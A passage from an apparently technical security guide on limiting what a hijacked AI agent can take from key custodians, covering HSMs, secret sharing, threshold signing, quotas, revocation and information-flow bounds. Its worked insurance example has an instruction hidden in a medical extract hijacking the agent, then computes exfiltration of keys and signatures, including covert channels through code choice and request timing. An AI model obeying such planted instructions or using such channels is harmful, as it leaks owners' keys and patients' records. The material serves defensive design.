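An HSM normally encrypts its backups so that only another module from the same manufacturer can restore them, and restoring them often requires a set of smart cards. A thief with the backup, the cards and a suitable module can create a working copy of the key. Deleting the key from the original HSM doesn't remove it from the backup, so the owner has to track and destroy old backups too.

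Moving to another provider creates a similar risk, because an owner can transfer a key only if it is extractable or a copy already exists outside. Leaving the old key in place is usually safer. A software publisher can create a new signing key at the new provider and have customers' computers accept both keys for a while. For encrypted files, the owner has to rewrap only the data keys.

Administrators who can change a key's policy can also schedule its deletion. AWS KMS waits 7 to 30 days before deleting a key, which gives the owner time to notice. The cloud provider controls whose requests reach the key, so a government may also order it to grant access. A customer can keep the main key in its own HSM and have AWS send each unwrapping request there. The customer can then cut AWS off, but if the HSM fails, every service that depends on the key stops.

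### Quorums, split keys and threshold signing

Quorum approval, such as requiring smart cards from three of five administrators, prevents one dishonest or hijacked administrator from exporting a key, but it slows emergency changes. The key remains whole inside the custodian, so anyone who takes over the software that counts the approvals can ignore them. Cyata found that an attacker running code on a Vault server could subvert Control Groups, the multiple-approval feature in Vault's commercial edition.

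A split key has no single holder. In Shamir's method, the owner hides the secret S in a formula and gives each person one result. To let any two of three people recover S = 7, the owner could choose a random number, here 5, and compute

f(x) = 7 + 5x mod 23.

The three shares are f(1) = 12, f(2) = 17 and f(3) = 22. Someone with the first and third shares sees that f rises by 10 over two steps, or 5 per step, and subtracts 5 from 12 to get S = 7. A single share gives no information about S, because every possible secret fits it equally well.

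Splitting a key also makes backups safer. Suppose each storage place has a 5% chance of theft and, separately, a 5% chance of destruction. If a thief needs t of n shares, the chance that they obtain the key is

Σ C(n, i) · 0.05ⁱ · 0.95ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from t to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i places out of n. The owner loses the key if fewer than t shares survive.

| Arrangement | Chance of theft | Chance of loss |
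|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 5% | 5% |
| Three full copies | 14% | 0.01% |
| Three shares, all needed | 0.01% | 14% |
| Any two of three shares | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Any three of five shares | 0.1% | 0.1% |

These figures assume that the risks to each share are independent, so they don't apply to five shares in one company's cloud account, which would be little safer than one copy. The shares also have to be brought together to use the key, and an attacker can copy the whole key at that moment. Vault, for example, splits the key that unlocks it into five shares by default, any three of which are enough. Once Vault is running, the whole key is in the server's memory, where Cyata's attack would have exposed it.

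Threshold signing avoids this by never reassembling the key. In the earlier RSA example, with n = 55 and d = 27, the custodian signed 2 as 18. Two custodians could instead hold d₁ = 10 and d₂ = 17, which sum to 27. The first computes 2¹⁰ mod 55 = 34 and the second computes 2¹⁷ mod 55 = 7. Multiplying these gives 34 × 7 mod 55 = 18, the same signature, although neither custodian ever had d. Customers check it with the ordinary public key and needn't know that two custodians produced it.

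An attacker then has to break into enough custodians to extract the key, which is harder if they run different software and have different administrators. But every signature requires several machines to be available and exchange messages. The protocols are also more complicated than ordinary signing, particularly for ECDSA, where each signature uses the inverse of a nonce that no participant may know. In August 2023, the security company Fireblocks disclosed BitForge, a group of flaws in widely used threshold ECDSA software that let an attacker who controlled one participant recover the entire private key.

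Threshold signing doesn't prevent misuse if every custodian accepts the same login. A hijacked agent could send its request to each of them and receive a valid signature. To prevent this, at least one custodian whose share is needed has to check the request against information the agent can't change, such as the list of claimants' accounts in the insurance job.

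## Calculating what a model or its host can take away

Nobody can list every trick a hijacked agent might try, so owners are better off calculating limits that hold whatever the agent does. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) takes this approach to permissions. It treats the model and everything in its context as potentially hostile, and aims to limit an agent's extra authority over any period.

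### Five quantities

For one caller and one attack, the owner can calculate:

| Quantity | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Key material | Every key, password or token that the caller receives or can compute |
| Uses | For each operation, at most min(q, r·t) |
| Plaintext | Everything the caller can decrypt, plus everything the custodian returns |
| Lifetime | For each signature, certificate, token or unwrapped key, the time until it stops working |
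| Data out | The number of permitted requests multiplied by their largest size |

Here q is the quota, r is the highest rate at which the custodian answers requests, and t is the time from the takeover until the attacker loses access. If the quota resets at midnight, an attack from 23:00 to 01:00 can use two days' quotas, so q has to include both.

The owner knows q and r in advance but can only guess t. The attacker who took METR's API key used it for three weeks. At one request a second, an attacker could make about 1.8 million requests in that time. A quota of 30 requests a day would limit the total to about 630.

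A small quota gives little protection if a single use of the credential can delete the only backup. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that no credential available to an agent should be able to delete or rewrite backups. It also warns that read-only access limits what an agent can change but not what it can disclose, because anything the agent reads may end up in the model's output.

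The figure for data out is correct only if the agent has no other route to the internet. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a gateway that checks agents' tool calls, lists three defences against tools that bypass it. From weakest to strongest, they are checking the agent's configuration files, making the gateway the network's only exit, and using a broker to keep all the secrets on the gateway. This ranking makes sense for protecting credentials, but limiting data out requires the network restriction, because an agent without credentials can still post a customer's file on a public website.

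Some researchers combine the risks into a single number. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) gives each service v a weight w(v) and each login x a probability of compromise p(x). It then adds up, over all logins,

p(x) · (total weight of the services that x can reach).

This helps an owner divide services among logins, because it shows that the logins most likely to be compromised should reach little of value. But logins with the same score may need different controls. A login with a 2% chance of compromise and a reach of 25 scores 0.5, as does one with a 0.1% chance and a reach of 500. A quota may be enough for the first, while the second may need a person to check every operation.

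*Bounded Agents* (2026) instead gives each agent a budget. Every resource has a score between 0 and 1, and each agent in a chain inherits what the agents before it have spent. With 0.3 left, a hijacked sub-agent could use a resource that scores 0.2 or one that scores 0.25, but not both. The protection depends on the scores. If the owner scores unwrapping a file key as one small use, the budget won't reflect that an attacker can keep using the key for years.

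### What still works after the owner revokes access

A custodian checks the agent's login whenever the agent requests an operation, so disabling the login prevents further operations. Signatures and keys that the custodian has already produced still work afterward, because a customer's computer can check a signature, and an attacker can decrypt a file with a copied key, without contacting the custodian.

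When an owner disables an AWS KMS key, the key becomes unusable almost immediately, but data keys it has already unwrapped still work, according to AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*. A virtual machine that is already using a disk encrypted under the KMS key carries on as before, because the server's hardware keeps the unwrapped data key while the disk is attached. If someone detaches the disk, AWS removes the data key from the hardware, and the disk can't be attached again because KMS can't unwrap the data key with a disabled KMS key. An attacker with a copy of the data key could keep using it after the KMS key was disabled.

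Short-lived logins limit how long a stolen copy is useful. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), the broker creates a 15-minute AWS login for an approved change, and refuses to create one if the owner has revoked the approval. If the owner revokes the approval a minute after the broker creates the login, anyone who has copied the login can still use it for another 14 minutes to do anything its policies allow.

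An attacker can also collect signatures to use later. For each DPoP request, the caller signs a statement that includes the date and time. *RFC 9449*, the DPoP standard, gives the example of a bank employee who signs statements with future dates on a bank computer, then uses them from another machine to avoid the bank's audit controls. Keeping the private key in hardware doesn't prevent this, but the receiving service can, by requiring each statement to include an unpredictable value that the service issued recently.

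| What the attacker has | What the owner must do to end its effect |
|---|---|
| A signature | Get everyone who checks signatures to reject the key or the signed document |
| A certificate | Get browsers or other software to reject it, or wait for it to expire |
| An access token | Have the service cancel it, or wait for it to expire |
| DPoP statements with future dates | Cancel the access token they belong to, or have the service require fresh values |
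| An unwrapped data key | Re-encrypt the data, which doesn't protect copies the attacker already has |

### An agent hijacked in phase 2

The insurance job from earlier shows how to calculate all five quantities. The numbers in this example are invented. In phase 2, the agent drafts decisions from extracts of medical letters, under these conditions:

- Each phase has an independent 32-byte key. The custodian gives the agent P2, refuses to unwrap P1 again and withholds P3 until a new process starts phase 3.
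- P2 opens 50 extracts of 4 KB each.
- A signing service signs requests to hospitals for missing records, at most two a minute and 30 a night. Each signature is 64 bytes long, and hospitals accept a signed request for 90 days.
- A broker connects the agent to an outside service that estimates the cost of a treatment. It allows 200 requests a night, at most ten a minute. A request can be up to 4 KB long and a reply up to 1 KB.

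An instruction hidden in an extract gives an attacker control of the agent at the start of phase 2. The attacker already has copies of the encrypted files. The owner disables the agent's logins after 45 minutes.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Key material | P2, but not P1, P3, the signing key or the broker's token | 32 bytes |
| Uses of the signing key | min(30, 2 × 45) | 30 signatures |
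| Uses of the cost service | min(200, 10 × 45) | 200 requests |
| Plaintext | 50 × 4 KB of extracts + 200 × 1 KB of replies | 400 KB |
| Lifetime | Signed requests; P2 | 90 days; no end |
| Data out | 200 × 4 KB | 800 KB |

If the owner had reacted after 10 minutes, the attacker would have had only 20 signatures and 100 requests. Both quotas are used up after 20 minutes, so reacting later than that doesn't reduce either number.

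The 800 KB limit protects less than it seems to, because P2 and the 30 signatures total only 1,952 bytes and the agent can send them all in a single request. The attacker can then open the stolen extracts on another computer and has 90 days to send the signed requests to hospitals. The attacker would need to be able to read what the cost service receives, perhaps through an account there, and an owner calculating the worst case should assume that they can.

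It would be safer for the custodian to keep P2 and decrypt the extracts on request. The attacker would get no phase key and would have to send out the extracts instead. At one extract per request, that would take 50 requests, or five minutes. To stop this, the broker could accept only a treatment code from a list of 14,000. Choosing one code conveys log₂ 14,000, or about 13.8 bits, so 200 requests could carry about 344 bytes, roughly a twelfth of one extract. The agent could also send information by varying the delay before each request. If the service could distinguish 1,024 different delays, this would add 10 bits per request, or 250 bytes over 200 requests.

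These figures cover only phase 2. If a draft decision carries the attacker's instruction into phase 3, the owner has to repeat the calculation with P3 and the bank details.

### How much an output can reveal

The calculation with treatment codes uses a result from quantitative information flow, the study of how much a program's output reveals about a secret. An output of n bits reveals at most n bits. To see why, let p be the chance of guessing the secret in one try without seeing the output. For any particular output, the chance that it appears and that the attacker's best guess is then correct is at most p. There are at most 2ⁿ possible outputs, so

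chance of a correct guess ≤ 2ⁿ · p.

In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) prove that the increase is also at most a factor of 2ⁿ when the attacker wants something related to the secret rather than the secret itself, or has several guesses. One of their examples is a password typed over SSH, where an eavesdropper can measure the time between keystrokes.

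This ceiling is more reliable than an average. Smith (2011), in *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy*, warned that the standard averages from information theory give poor security guarantees. Bultan (2021), in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, compares two programs to explain the problem. For a random 256-bit secret, the results are:

| Program | Average leak | Chance of guessing the secret afterwards |
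|---|---|---|
| Prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1 | 32.2 bits | About 1 in 8 |
| Always prints the last 33 bits | 33 bits | 1 in 2²²³ |

The first program leaks less on average but is far more dangerous. Counting possible outputs shows the danger, because that program has more than 2²⁵³ of them.

The ceiling is most useful for long secrets. An agent that could send out 800 KB a night would need more than 3,000 years to copy a 1-terabyte file of an AI model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes a control based on this idea, which limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights. The protection depends on how much traffic the owner has to allow. If a service normally sends its customers a terabyte a day, an attacker who could hide data in a tenth of that traffic would need only ten days to copy the same file. Unlike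 a small part of a model, a small part of a customer database can be valuable on its own. At 4 KB per customer, 800 KB is 200 people's records.

The ceiling is useless for short keys, because once an output is as long as the key, the formula allows a 100% chance of a correct guess. An ECDSA signature of 512 bits is long enough that the ceiling doesn't rule out a single signature revealing a whole 256-bit private key. An attacker with unlimited computing power could even work out the private key from the public key alone. The owner therefore needs a cryptographic argument that nobody with realistic computing power can do this, and a device that doesn't leak part of the key with each signature. Neither helps if the agent holds the key, because it can send the whole key in one request.

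*Big-Key Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Kane and Rogaway, 2016) proposes making keys so large that a ceiling on how much data an attacker can take helps protect them. Suppose the key is a terabyte long. To encrypt a message, the program picks a random number, uses it to select 500 positions in the key, and hashes the bits at those positions into an ordinary short key. An attacker who has already copied a tenth of the big key has about a 1 in 2²⁷⁴ chance of predicting all 500 bits. Encryption remains fast because the program reads so little of the key.

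The method protects the privacy of messages from malware that copied part of the key earlier. It can't protect signatures, because malware that can use the key can make a signature and send out the signature instead of the key. Champion, Waters and Wu (2025), in *Adaptively-Secure Big-Key Identity-Based Encryption*, also point out that users have to store the big key on all their devices. An owner with an HSM can usually keep a short key inside it and avoid both the storage and the copying.

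### Four designs against three adversaries

The table compares four ways of protecting a credential. "Takes" means the adversary can extract the credential, and "uses" means they can misuse it but not extract it. The daemon runs under its own user account, and the HSM's keys are non-exportable.

| Design | Hijacked model | Host's administrator | Person with physical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets in environment variables | Takes | Takes | Takes, if the machine is running |
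| Daemon on the same machine | Uses | Takes | Takes, if the machine is running or its disk is unencrypted |
| HSM with quotas | Uses, up to the quota | Uses, up to the quota | Uses, up to the quota; takes only by defeating the HSM |
| Broker in its own TEE, with operation binding | Uses, if a person approves | Uses, if a person approves; takes only by breaking the TEE | May take |

An administrator with complete control of the host gets no more from an HSM than a hijacked model does. The administrator can use the agent's login to request signatures, but the HSM won't release the key. In the insurance example, the administrator could make the same 30 signatures, which would leave none for the real agent that night. The limit of 30 holds only if the HSM or another machine counts the signatures, because the administrator can bypass a count kept by software on the host.

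A coding agent that can become root can read the daemon's memory, so it should be counted as an administrator. An HSM protects the key even from root, but this advantage over a daemon is hard to see in a test that only attacks the model.

With operation binding, an administrator who controls the agent can make only payments that a person approves, but the administrator can still read the bank's reply once it reaches the agent's memory. If the owner replaced individual approvals with a standing grant, the entries for the model and the administrator would become "uses, within the grant".

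The most elaborate design does worse than the HSM in the last column because of the physical attacks on TEEs. Operation binding doesn't protect against these attacks, because someone who copies the bank token from the broker's memory can use it without the broker. Owners who need both signatures and web requests can keep the signing keys in an HSM and give the broker only tokens they can cancel quickly.
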